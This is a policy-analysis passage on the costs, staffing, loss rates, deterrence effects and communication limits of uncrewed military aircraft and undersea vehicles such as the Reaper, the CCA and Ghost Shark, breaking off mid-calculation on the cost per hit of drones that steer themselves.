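The Air Force assigns ten pilots and ten sensor operators to each patrol, according to *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016), a study for the Pentagon. Each job therefore takes nearly twice the about five employees needed to fill an ordinary post around the clock. Each pilot spends about 876 hours a year at the controls, roughly half a normal working year, and needs the rest for administrative duties, further training and time off.

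Even ten was not always enough, because crews spent so much time on combat missions that they had little left for training or leave. In 2017 the Air Force approved a policy of alternating combat with periods for training and leave, but it then struggled to find enough people. In September 2019, a fifth of its drone pilot posts and 28% of its sensor operator posts were empty. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) also found a shortage of instructors. The Air Force had based its number of instructor posts on a 49-day course that had since grown to 83 days. One premise of the argument for autonomy is that operators are scarce, and that was true of these crews.

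Not all of the 170 or 200 people are needed because the aircraft is uncrewed. CSIS argues that the number of analysts depends on how much video an aircraft collects, and that a crewed aircraft carrying the same cameras for the same hours would need just as many. This seems right. For the RQ-4, an Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that each patrol took about 260 people, about 160 of them imagery analysts. Most of the maintenance workers would also be needed if the Reaper carried a crew.

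The Reaper still needs a pilot and a sensor operator, but most of them work in the United States and can go home after a shift, so the Air Force rotates fewer crews through bases abroad. Personnel for a Reaper cost about as much per aircraft as for an F-22 fighter, but far less per flying hour, because the Reaper spends much more time in the air.

Lower hourly costs did not reduce total spending either. While the RQ-4 fleet grew to more than 32,000 flying hours a year, the U-2 kept flying its usual 16,000 to 17,000. Predators and Reapers together flew 385,000 hours in fiscal 2017, about six times as many as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft. Commanders had wanted more surveillance than crewed aircraft could supply, and they used the extra hours. CSIS's *Reaching Farther, Risking Less* lists lower purchase costs and lower costs per flying hour among the advantages of remotely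 operated systems, but an air force with both advantages can still spend more on surveillance every year by flying more hours.

### Fewer training flights, fewer aircraft

All the comparisons so far give every flying hour equal weight. But pilots fly many hours just to stay in practice, and aircraft spend others travelling to and from the place they are meant to watch. If only a share u of the hours is useful, each useful hour costs (A/H + r)/u. An uncrewed aircraft could have a large advantage in cost per useful hour that the 17% figure does not include.

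The RQ-4's cost advantage depends on how far away the area it watches is. An RQ-4 can stay up for 32 hours and spend 24 of them watching an area 1,200 miles from its base. A crewed jet that flew at 500 miles an hour and stayed up for ten hours without refuelling would have only about five hours there. At the life-cycle costs in the table, each hour over the area would cost about $47,000 with the RQ-4 and $81,000 with the crewed jet, so the RQ-4 would cost 42% less. If the area were next to the runway, this advantage would almost disappear.

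The argument about training is more ambitious, because it concerns how many aircraft a force has to buy. *The $100 Billion Question* (2015), from CNAS, another Washington research institute, made this argument about the US Navy's next carrier fighter. CNAS estimated that the Navy would need 463 crewed aircraft: 240 in its ten carrier air wings, 89 for training, 49 in depot maintenance and 85 to replace losses over 25 years. If software flew the aircraft, every one would fly equally well from the day it left the factory, and remote operators would give orders without needing to practise handling it.

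In its most cautious case, CNAS cut the 89 training aircraft to 16, kept for ground crews and for squadrons practising alongside crewed aircraft. Fewer aircraft would sit in depots and fewer would crash in training, so the total number of aircraft falls to roughly 365 under the study's other assumptions. At the lowest prices CNAS considered, $130 million per aircraft and $29,000 per flying hour, this saves about $27 billion, close to CNAS's minimum of $30 billion.

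CNAS thought a saving of more than $100 billion was more likely. Even at the study's highest prices, cutting the training squadron would save only about $47 billion. Most of the rest would have to come from the carrier squadrons flying fewer hours or having fewer aircraft.

CNAS called its study a "think piece". It explicitly assumed that the uncrewed aircraft would cost the same to build as the crewed one and be at least as capable. It also assumed that the crewed fighter would have three losses per 100,000 flying hours, based on the F/A-18's accident record. The RQ-4's rate of 2.3 is lower, so although drones crash more often than a converted airliner, they do not necessarily crash more often than a fighter that lands on ships.

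Evidence on actual training is mixed. When CNAS wrote, RQ-4 crews already did all their flight-control training and about 40% of their mission training in simulators. Initial training cost $70,446 for a drone pilot and $1,463,797 for a fighter pilot, according to figures in Norton. For ten pilots with ten-year careers, the difference comes to only about $160 for each hour of a continuous patrol. The practice flights that follow cost more, and the record on those is less encouraging. The US Army evidently still thought its drone operators needed real flights, since it set its drone units a minimum goal of 340 flight hours a year for training. GAO found that 61 of 73 units flew less than half of that in fiscal 2015.

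That does not refute the CNAS argument, which depends on software flying the aircraft. But moving the pilot to the ground is not enough to achieve the saving. A force must also trust the software to handle the aircraft, let operators practise in simulators, and buy fewer airframes. The training saving is therefore a better economic argument for autonomy than for remote operation. It may be the largest saving from removing the pilot from the aircraft, but it is still mainly a forecast.

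### What the Navy's plans left out

The US Navy had not produced the figures needed to make such a comparison for uncrewed vessels. Its shipbuilding plan of December 2020 included $4.3 billion over five years for 21 of them. In 2022 GAO found that the plan left out the cost of operating and maintaining the vessels, and of the "digital infrastructure" they need to run without crews, such as data stores, simulators and software laboratories. The Navy therefore had only part of A in the formula and no estimate of r.

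A senior Navy official expected the digital infrastructure alone to cost billions, but the Navy had budgeted $293 million for it. Because many vessels would share the infrastructure, its cost per vessel depends on how many the Navy buys. If it cost $2 billion, that would be about $95 million per vessel for the first 21 uncrewed vessels, or about $14 million per vessel for the 143 the Navy hoped to have by 2045.

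The Navy replied that the technology was too immature for it to model operating costs, and that it does not make life-cycle estimates for prototypes. GAO pointed out that the Navy often includes early estimates for ships that do not yet have life-cycle costs, such as a planned light amphibious warship. GAO's argument is stronger. A rough range would have been useful, especially since the Navy was promoting uncrewed vessels as affordable.

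The Navy agreed to develop cost estimates but had not completed them as of GAO's latest update, in September 2024. It did not plan to complete them until the vessels entered formal acquisition programmes, which could be several years away. GAO still lists its recommendation as open. Meanwhile, the Navy was buying and testing increasing numbers of uncrewed systems.

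## Vehicles cheap enough to lose

A peacetime life-cycle cost counts each lost aircraft as an accident. In wartime, an air force may send aircraft where it expects the enemy to shoot some down, and it has to decide how many losses it can accept.

### Attritable, expendable and survivable

An *expendable* vehicle makes one trip. LUCAS, an American attack drone, dives into its target and explodes. An *attritable* vehicle normally comes back and flies again, but costs little enough that its owner will accept some losses. The MQ-58 Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet that the US Marine Corps has on order, costs $6 million to $8 million without some of its mission systems, according to *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each* (Trevithick, 2026). A *survivable* vehicle is one whose designers have spent heavily to keep it from being destroyed. The F-35 fighter, whose shape and coatings make it hard for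 radar to detect, costs around $90 million.

The Reaper drone fits all three categories poorly. It is slow and easy to hit, yet it costs $30 million to $50 million, depending on its sensors and weapons. The United States had lost 45 of them in its war with Iran by 13 August 2026, about a quarter of the fleet, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). At those prices, the losses total $1.4 billion to $2.3 billion.

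The Air Force now wants at least 180 replacements, called Massed Modular Aircraft, at about $10 million each before sensors and weapons. To reach that price, it is deliberately giving up some performance and some ability to survive, and it may also buy aircraft with shorter service lives.

### The expected loss per sortie

A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. The average cost of losses on each sortie is:

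expected loss per sortie = p(V + K)

Here p is the chance of losing the vehicle, V is its price, and K is the cost of replacing its crew, which is mostly training. If nobody is aboard, K is zero.

A $90 million crewed fighter with a 1% chance of being shot down has an expected loss of $0.9 million per sortie, plus 1% of K. If K is $10 million, an assumed round figure for bringing a new pilot up to the old one's standard, the total is $1 million. A $25 million uncrewed jet with a 3% chance of being shot down has an expected loss of $0.75 million. The uncrewed jet is 72% cheaper to buy, but its expected loss is only 25% lower because it is three times as likely to be shot down. If that chance rose to 4%, the two aircraft would have the same expected loss.

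The uncrewed jet would probably be shot down more often, because commanders would send it to places where they would hesitate to send a pilot, and its designers would have saved money by leaving out some of the protection. It may also be less capable. If two uncrewed jets are needed to do the work of one crewed fighter, the expected loss doubles to $1.5 million. Adding $10 million of sensors and weapons to one uncrewed jet would raise its expected loss to $1.05 million, slightly more than the fighter's.

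Even an affordable loss rate can shrink a fleet quickly. If 100 uncrewed jets each fly once a day with a 3% chance of loss per flight, about 40 are left after a month. At 1%, about 74 are left. An air force that plans on heavy losses therefore needs cheap jets and a factory that can build them as fast as they are lost.

High losses also change how long an aircraft should last. At a loss rate of 3% per sortie, the average aircraft survives about 33 sorties. If each sortie lasts 20 hours, that is less than 700 flying hours, so most of the life of an airframe built to fly 20,000 hours would go unused. This supports the Air Force's interest in shorter service lives, but only if there is a war. In a long peace, the owner would have to replace short-lived aircraft even without combat losses.

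The formula p(V + K) leaves out the value of the pilot's life, because K covers only the cost of a replacement pilot. US transport regulators use about $13 million for each death that a safety rule prevents, and including that sum would raise the fighter's expected loss by just $0.13 million per sortie. No democratic government could plan as if the pilot mattered so much less than the aircraft. Over 1,000 sorties at a 1% loss rate, ten fighters go down, and their pilots may die, become prisoners, or need a rescue that endangers other crews. That prospect can stop a government from flying the mission at all, which is a much larger effect than any cost in the formula.

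### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is applying this reasoning to fighters. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters, whose pilots direct them. They could attack targets, scout, or jam enemy radar. The Air Force calls them semi-autonomous, which in the Pentagon's usage means that a person chooses the targets.

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered two Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) designs into production, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril. It wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. By September the near-term aim had grown. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) reported that Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, intended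 to have at least 500 in service by 2032. The figure of 1,000 comes from a 2023 planning assumption that two CCAs would accompany each of about 500 advanced fighters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025).

In June the exact price of the CCA was classified. The officer in charge of the purchase said only that it met or beat the goal of a third of the cost of an F-35, or roughly $30 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The latest official figure, from September, is $20 million, which Defense One's *After heavy Reaper drone loses in Iran, Air Force accelerates affordable future* (2026) describes as a rough goal for the bare airframe. An Air Force spokesperson confirmed that it excludes the cost of equipping the aircraft for a mission.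 The usual F-35 price of $90 million includes radar and other sensors, so comparing the two figures makes the CCA look cheaper than it is.

For fiscal 2027 the Air Force requested $996.5 million to start buying CCAs. That would buy just under 50 at $20 million each, but some of the money will go to spare parts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* also puts development spending since fiscal 2024 at almost $1.91 billion, with another $1.37 billion requested for 2027. Spread over the first 150 aircraft, development adds about $22 million to each, more than the price of the airframe. Spread over 1,000, it adds about $3 million. Development spending doesn't belong in the expected loss per sortie, because the design doesn't have to be developed again when a CCA is shot down.

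The Air Force buys the software that flies the missions under separate contracts from the aircraft. Six companies may compete for licences. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, are working under six-month contracts to get their software ready, and the Air Force plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives its crews a combat capability they need. Every supplier must follow a government-owned technical standard so that one company's software can run on another's aircraft.

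This arrangement suits an aircraft that may not last long. When a jet is lost, so are its engine and radar, but the Air Force can load the same software onto the next one and send corrections to the whole fleet. A prototype FQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026, and test flights resumed about six weeks later with a software fix. However, an enemy who finds a flaw in the software could use it against every aircraft running the same version.

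How much a CCA should cost is still undecided, and estimates have ranged from $5 million to $30 million. The Air Force first imagined the second batch, Increment 2, as a sophisticated stealth aircraft. It reconsidered after wargames suggested that large numbers of simpler aircraft would be more useful in a Pacific war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. Officials also expect much of the training to be virtual, so the aircraft would fly less in peacetime. If that works, the programme will be the first large test of the training savings that CNAS forecast in 2015.

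### What it costs to shoot one down

The cost-exchange ratio is what an attack costs the attacker divided by what stopping it costs the defender. When the ratio is below one, the defender spends more than the attacker.

Published prices for small attack drones are rough. The blog Live in the Future lists a LUCAS at $35,000 and the small drones that Ukrainian operators steer into vehicles by video at $500 to $2,000. The defender's prices in the table below are assumptions. The highest is close to what the US Army pays for its newest Patriot missile, and the lowest is in the price range of a simple drone built to ram other drones.

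| Attacker's vehicle | Defender's weapon (assumed price) | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LUCAS, $35,000 | Large missile, $4 million | 0.009 |
| LUCAS, $35,000 | Interceptor drone, $5,000 | 7 |
| Massed Modular Aircraft, $10 million | Small missile, $100,000 | 100 |
| CCA, $20 million | Small missile, $100,000 | 200 |
| Reaper, $30 million | Small missile, $100,000 | 300 |

Whether a drone costs more to stop than to launch depends on which weapons the defender has. A defender who uses a large missile spends more than $100 for every dollar the drone cost, while an interceptor drone gives the defender the cost advantage.

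The lower rows are a problem for attritable aircraft. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Massed Modular Aircraft*, the Pentagon's request to industry, argues that relying on aircraft costing over $30 million is unsustainable against increasingly cheap air defences. But even a $10 million aircraft costs 100 times as much as the $100,000 missile that hits it. The attacker can still do better if most of the missiles miss. If only 3% hit, the defender uses about 33 missiles, worth $3.3 million, for each aircraft, and the cost ratio falls from 100 to about 3. Cutting the aircraft's price therefore helps only if the designers do not also make it much easier to hit.

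The ratio also leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. Firing a $4 million missile at a $35,000 drone makes sense if the drone has an even chance of destroying a $100 million radar. But the defender can run out of missiles, and buying replacements takes more than a week. According to a Congressional Budget Office report summarized in Defense Daily's *Meink Directs MMA Acceleration, USAF Eyes $10 Million Unit Cost*, the United States has probably used up between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025.

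Defenders incur some costs before anyone launches a drone. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) estimates that it would cost about $74 million to equip a typical American military installation, five miles by five, against drones that cost less than $250,000 each. That pays for four radars, twelve systems that detect and jam radio signals, four sets of interceptors, sixteen handheld jammers and a command system to coordinate them. Support and repairs would cost another $5 million a year. If the Army added a company of 66 soldiers to operate the equipment around the clock, that would cost a further $6.6 million a year.

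CBO expects the equipment to last only four or five years because drones are changing so quickly. With the purchase spread over that period, one installation would cost $26 million to $30 million a year, including support and soldiers. Equipping all 824 installations in the government's database would cost about $61 billion, though many would not need the full set and a large enough attack could still overwhelm it.

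The estimate also shows how defences encourage attackers to use autonomous drones. Protecting a site with the twelve radio systems alone would cost about $13 million. These systems use no ammunition, so jamming each additional drone costs almost nothing. But they do not work on drones without a radio link, and CBO notes that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that follow programmed routes or trail a fibre-optic cable. To stop those, the defender needs the radars and interceptors, which account for most of the other $61 million. An attacker who slightly improves a cheap drone's software can therefore greatly increase the cost of defending every base within its range.

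### Deterrence with nobody at risk

A vehicle cheap enough to lose may not deter anyone. Governments often station their own people in the path of a possible attack, because an enemy who kills them can expect a serious response. Panter, a former US naval officer, argues in *Unmanned Ships* that a navy likewise deters enemies and reassures allies by showing that its country has something at stake, and that "risking an unmanned asset hardly compares to risking a destroyer and her crew". Panter accepts that large uncrewed vessels could add to the firepower that deterrence also requires.

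In one set of wargames, players could send either a B-2 bomber or an uncrewed aircraft with similar abilities. Some chose the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019). Many teams asked to send both. Erik Lin-Greenberg, the political scientist who described the results, said the crewed bomber signalled resolve and the uncrewed one signalled capability and robustness.

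Those players were choosing a signal, and nobody tested whether an opponent would have believed it. One counterargument is that a threat is easier to believe if the side making it would lose little by carrying it out. A government that loses only drones may be able to keep up for months a campaign that it would abandon if pilots were dying. Panter's objection is strongest for peacetime patrols, where a ship is there mainly because attacking it would have serious consequences. It is weaker for the CCA, which will normally fly beside crewed fighters.

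### How officers respond when a drone is shot down

Deterrence depends partly on what happens after an attack. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether losing a drone provokes a weaker response than losing a crewed aircraft. Twenty-eight people with military experience, randomly assigned to teams of three to five, played seven games. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

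Every team received the same scenario except for the aircraft. Katunia, a fictional country, was in a territorial dispute with Dakastan, a fictional American ally. A Katunian missile brought down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft inside Dakastan's airspace. In four games the aircraft was a Predator drone. In the other three it was an MC-12, a crewed turboprop, and all four people aboard died.

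All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams instead proposed protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights, or a show of force near the border. Two of the teams that lost a crew wanted to punish Katunia, but no drone team did.

Seven games are very few, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance that they would be exactly the three with the crewed aircraft is one in 35. Lin-Greenberg's survey experiment on military officers also supported the result.

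The cause of the difference is less certain. The crewed scenario included four deaths, so the games cannot separate the effect of having people aboard from the effect of their deaths. A crew that ejected safely might have produced a milder response. The aircraft also differed in price, at $17 million for the MC-12 and just over $4 million for the Predator, although the players seem to have cared mainly about the deaths. Contrary to Lin-Greenberg's expectations, the drone teams were slightly more likely to worry that a weak response would damage America's reputation (three of four teams, compared with two of the three that lost a crew), yet they still held back.

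The players were also military officers rather than elected leaders, and they wrote plans without an opposing team to respond. Real cases are consistent with the game's results, though each has its own circumstances. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump pointed out that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

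Other researchers are less confident that drones calm a crisis. In Lin-Greenberg's account, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) warn that governments' policies for responding to each other's drones are unclear, which could lead to misunderstanding and escalation, though they accept that losing a drone need not have that effect. Lyall (2020) suggests that cheap drones could make it easier to restart frozen conflicts. Lin-Greenberg adds that countries may stop showing restraint after repeated losses, especially if they have few drones.

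This evidence also partly supports Panter's objection. If shooting down a drone brings a diplomatic protest while shooting down a crewed aircraft brings airstrikes, an opponent has good reason to shoot at drones. Restraint keeps a crisis small but puts each drone at greater risk, so an owner who wants that restraint has to budget for a higher p.

### Whether bloodless force gets used more often

The other objection is that leaders will use force more readily if none of their own people can die. Most of the evidence supports this. Lin-Greenberg's review of earlier work cites studies which found that US presidents, national security officials and the American public were more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), for example, found this for the public in survey experiments. But Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler (2009) found that Americans cared more about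 a war's aims and its chance of success than about casualties. If so, removing the casualties should change public support less than the objection assumes.

Commanders ordered far more hours of surveillance flights once drones made them cheaper, which also fits the objection. A strike is a graver decision than surveillance, but a government that already has an armed drone overhead has one less decision to make before carrying out a strike.

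Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones lead to more frequent use of force but argues that the resulting confrontations stay smaller, an argument extended to book length in *The Remote Revolution* (2025). If both claims are true, whether drones make the world safer depends on which effect is larger. Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, each with a 5% chance of growing into a war. They would fight an average of one war every two years. If drones triple the number of incidents but cut the chance of escalation to 1%, the average falls to about one war every three years. If the chance falls only to 2%, wars become more frequent than before. The wargames support the claim that confrontations involving drones stay smaller, but seven games are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

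They also cover only the loss of unarmed drones. A drone strike that kills people is different. The attacker has lost nobody and may feel no pressure to escalate, but the country it attacked has deaths to respond to, and the fact that the drone had no pilot on board gives that country no reason to hold back.

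## When an operator cannot reach the vehicle

An owner who can accept losing a vehicle can send it deep into hostile territory, where its link to an operator is most likely to fail. The effect of a failed link depends on what the operator was doing. A vehicle *depends on its link* for a task if the task goes wrong once the link becomes slow, low-bandwidth, unreliable or too dangerous to use.

### Four properties of a link

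| Property | What it measures | What a poor link rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time a signal takes each way | Dodging a sudden obstacle, landing an aircraft |
| Data rate | Bits carried per second | Watching live video, checking what a sensor has found |
| Reliability | Share of messages that arrive, and the length of the gaps | Continuous steering, stopping an action already under way |
| Risk of detection | Chance that an enemy locates the vehicle when it transmits | Routine reports from a vehicle that is hiding |

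An operator can tolerate a delay if events move slowly enough. Remote control of a task can work only if

2d/c + h < T

Here d is the distance between operator and vehicle, c is the speed of the signal, h is the time the operator needs to understand and respond, and T is the time from the first sign of trouble until it is too late. Radio travels at the speed of light, so over 100 km the first term is less than a thousandth of a second, which is far smaller than h.

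Steering needs a much more reliable link than giving orders does. If each message has a 90% chance of arriving, and losses are independent, an order sent three times fails to get through only once in a thousand attempts. But if steering needs ten messages in a row, all ten arrive only 35% of the time. A jammer is worse than random noise because it can block every copy of the order.

A vehicle can give away its position by transmitting but not by receiving, so one that stays silent can still pick up new instructions or an order to stop. Its commander has to send them without knowing what the vehicle has seen or whether it still works.

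### Why so little gets through sea water

Radio travels only a few metres through sea water, which conducts electricity and so absorbs the signal, according to *System Architecture and Communication Infrastructure for the RoboVaaS project* (2022). Very-low-frequency radio goes deeper, but it can carry only slow text, not speech, according to *CDMA for Underwater Acoustic Communication* (2021). Transmitting it takes an antenna far too large for a small submarine, so a vehicle could receive messages but not reply. Light can carry gigabits per second, but only over 50 to 100 metres, according to *A Survey of Rate-optimal Power Domain NOMA with Enabling Technologies* (2019), and murky water or sunlight shortens that range.

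That leaves sound, a cable or a trip to the surface. Sound carries for kilometres underwater but travels at only about 1,500 metres a second. A signal takes 6.7 seconds to travel 10 km, so an operator at that distance waits at least 13.3 seconds for a reply. *Underwater Optical Wireless Communications, Networking, and Localization* (2018) concludes that such delays make sound a poor choice for real-time control.

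Its low data rate is a bigger handicap. Water absorbs high-pitched sound faster than low-pitched sound, so only a narrow band of low frequencies travels far. *A Survey on Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2017) gives a usable bandwidth of more than 100 kHz within 100 metres and less than 1 kHz at 1,000 km. The rates in the table below come from *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024). The other columns assume a 100-kilobyte photograph and modest live video at 2 megabits per second.

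| Range | Data rate (kilobits per second) | Time to send one photograph | Time to send one second of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | Up to 100 | 8 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 1–5 km | About 20 | 40 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 5–100 km | About 10 | 1 minute 20 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Over 100 km | Up to 1 | 13 minutes | 33 minutes |

Even at the shortest range, video takes 20 times as long to send as to watch. Rates can also be much lower than these, and the same survey gives only tens to hundreds of bits per second for the low frequencies that travel furthest. NATO's common acoustic standard from 2017 has a range of up to 10 km and carries about 80 bits per second, so the photograph would take nearly three hours to send. Many underwater robots need up to tens of megabits per second, according to *CONet* (2019), which is about a thousand times what sound can carry.

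Suppose a vehicle 10 km from its operator is moving at 4 knots, about two metres a second, when its sonar picks up a fishing net 50 metres ahead. It will reach the net in 24 seconds. Sound takes 13.3 seconds to travel to the operator and back, so if the operator takes five seconds to respond, the order to turn arrives when the vehicle is 12 metres from the net. This calculation leaves out the time needed to send the sonar picture. A picture the size of the photograph would reach the operator about a minute after the vehicle hit the net.

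Messages also get lost. Sound bounces off the surface and the seabed, and the echoes blur the signal. *Disruption Tolerant Networks for Underwater Communications* (2019) attributes losses in Singapore's waters to noise from busy shipping and snapping shrimp.

A cable solves nearly all the problems of communicating with an underwater vehicle, which is why the robots that repair oil wells on the seabed have one. Their operators watch live video and can turn a valve using hand controls. But the cable requires a ship overhead and limits how far the robot can go. A vehicle at the surface can communicate by radio and satellite, but an enemy may see its mast or detect its transmissions.

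### What an underwater vehicle has to do alone

A free-swimming vehicle has to navigate by itself because satellite positioning stops working as soon as the antenna goes underwater. It measures its own acceleration and turning, and near the seabed it can bounce sound off the bottom to measure its speed over the ground. If the accumulated error is 0.1% of the distance travelled, an assumed figure for good equipment, a vehicle that has covered 1,000 nautical miles is nearly 2 km from its estimated position. In deep water, where the bottom is out of range, the error can be much larger. An undetected current of half a knot carries the vehicle 22 km off course in a day. To correct its position, the vehicle can compare the depth of the seabed with a chart, listen for beacons or come up for a satellite fix.

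An underwater vehicle that its operator cannot reach has to avoid obstacles, such as fishing nets, and deal with its own faults. A civilian vehicle with a leak can usually drop a weight, float up and call for help. In enemy waters, surfacing might deliver secret equipment to the enemy, so designers have to decide beforehand which faults justify surfacing, which should send the vehicle home and which it can ignore.

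An underwater vehicle has to determine when it has something worth reporting. An enemy may find it if it surfaces too often, but its report will be out of date if it waits too long.

Survey companies accept these limits because working without a cable saves them money. The Norwegian company Kongsberg makes the Hugin, a torpedo-shaped vehicle that maps the seabed. It follows lines its operators plan in advance, stores most of its measurements on board and uses sound mainly for short status reports. The alternative in deep water is to tow a sonar close to the bottom on several kilometres of cable, so every turn takes hours.

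A rough calculation for a survey of 20 parallel lines, each 10 km long, shows the difference, assuming that a ship and its crew cost $50,000 a day and that launch and recovery take half a day. Towing at 2.5 knots, with five hours for each turn, takes 6.3 days and costs about $310,000. A survey vehicle travelling at 4 knots and turning in five minutes finishes in 1.7 days. If the vehicle costs $5 million and lasts for 1,000 working days, and technicians, repairs and insurance add $15,000 a day, the ship and vehicle together cost $70,000 a day. The survey then costs about $120,000, roughly 60% less than towing.

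In this example the ship still carries its whole crew. The vehicle saves money by working faster without a cable, which it can do only because it steers itself. Sending it out from shore without the ship would save another $50,000 a day, but nobody would be nearby to recover it if it failed. If its sonar stopped recording in the first hour, the operators would not find out until it returned.

### Ghost Shark

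Australia is applying the same approach to military missions lasting weeks. The Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) announced a five-year, A$1.7 billion contract with Anduril to deliver, maintain and further develop the Ghost Shark. In the department's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025), ministers promised "dozens" of vehicles but kept the number secret. The contract would average A$71 million per vehicle for two dozen, or A$35 million for four dozen. The purchase price must be lower, because the contract also pays for maintenance and development.

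The Ghost Shark has no crew, so it doesn't need one large pressure hull. Anduril (2024) describes the design it is based on, the Dive-XL, as a freely flooded body of aluminium and fibreglass, with small off-the-shelf pressure vessels for the batteries, navigation and communications. The company says this lets it hire from the car industry instead of relying on specialist shipyard workers.

The Ghost Shark is less than 12 metres long and displaces less than 100 tonnes, according to The Strategist's *Sharks for filling the moat* (2025). Australia's crewed Collins-class submarines are 78 metres long and displace 3,100 tonnes. According to the article, the Ghost Shark will probably cruise at only 3 or 4 knots to save its batteries. Anduril claims a "multi-thousand mile range", which the article puts at 3,200 km or more. At those speeds, a 3,200 km voyage would take 18 to 24 days.

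For most of that time an operator could do very little. Anduril says the design can stay under water for weeks "without surfacing or intervention". The longest voyage it had reported by late 2024 lasted 100 hours. At 3 or 4 knots that is 560 to 740 km, well short of the full range. The Strategist predicts that the vehicle will recognise ships by their sound and decide whether to rise and report them by radio. It could also lie on the seabed awaiting orders. Admiral Mark Hammond, the head of Australia's armed forces, said at a press conference that artificial intelligence lets the Ghost Shark "behave much like a crewed submarine" and put the safety of other mariners first (Australian Department of Defence, 2026).

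The Ghost Shark programme has moved quickly. ASCA, the Australian defence department's innovation agency, dates the first prototype to April 2024. *Australia's Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential* (Ghost Fleet Journal, 2026) cites a Defense News report that the navy received the first vehicle for testing and acceptance in early 2026. In April the navy named the unit that will operate it. By October, Ghost Sharks were leaving the factory "at an increasing rate", according to a statement by the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, reprinted in *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Luck, 2026).

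The government also showed three payloads on 19 October (Arthur, 2026, *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*). *Australia's new Ghost Shark submarines grow some 'teeth'* (eNCA, 2026) lists them as up to 12 sea mines, Altius aerial drones, and equipment for special forces. Conroy said they would "do things we don't want humans to do". Deliveries and payloads do not prove that the fleet is ready for long missions, and Ghost Fleet Journal is right to treat acceptance testing and operational availability as different stages.

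The navy still has to pay people to support the Ghost Shark. When a reporter asked in 2025 how a stretched navy would cope, Hammond, then the navy's chief, said the vehicle needed no crew and left only "the sustainment challenge". But the new unit has a control centre and a team that travels with the vehicles, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). Those people prepare the mission, recover the vehicle and repair it. Because the vehicle is out of contact for so long, they have to do much of the operator's work before it leaves.

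### Satellite delay and where it matters

Aircraft have far better links, but signals sent by satellite still take time to arrive. A satellite that stays above one point on the equator orbits at about 36,000 km, so a signal takes 0.24 seconds to go up and back down. The video and the operator's response each make that trip, so the response reaches the aircraft at least half a second after the event, and processing the video can push the total past a second. Satellites in low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, cut the travel time to a few thousandths of a second, although ground networks still add some delay.

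An aircraft landing at 50 metres a second travels 50 metres during a one-second control delay, so the pilot's corrections may arrive too late and make matters worse. This is a good reason for the Reaper's launch crew to use a direct radio link. The Air Force has since also used software that lands the aircraft automatically.

Yet the distant crew, on the slower satellite link, aims the Reaper's weapons and decides whether to fire. That decision may follow minutes or hours of watching, so a delay that would make landing dangerous is usually tolerable. Delay therefore led designers to automate the handling of the aircraft while people kept the decision to attack.

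### Jamming, fibre and the last stretch in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine have a different problem, which is that both armies jam the frequencies drones use by filling them with noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer 1 km from a drone produces a signal there 100 times as strong as that of an equally powerful transmitter 10 km away. As the drone approaches its target, it often flies towards the jammer and away from its operator. It also drops low, where hills, trees and buildings can block the operator's signal even without jamming. The link is therefore often weakest in the final seconds, when a human pilot most needs it.

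In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one of several causes, and operator skill was another.

One remedy is to replace the radio link with optical fibre. Both sides fly drones that unwind a thin fibre behind them, which carries clear video with almost no delay and isn't affected by radio jamming. The reel takes up weight that could have gone to a larger battery or warhead, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the range, often to between 10 and 20 km. Even so, these drones weaken the argument that jamming makes autonomy inevitable, because they let both armies keep a person steering all the way to the target despite heavy jamming.

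The other remedy is to let software steer the last stretch. The operator picks a target on the screen, and the vehicle keeps heading towards it after the signal disappears. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%.

The effect on cost is large if those figures are even roughly right:

cost per hit = price of a drone / share that hit

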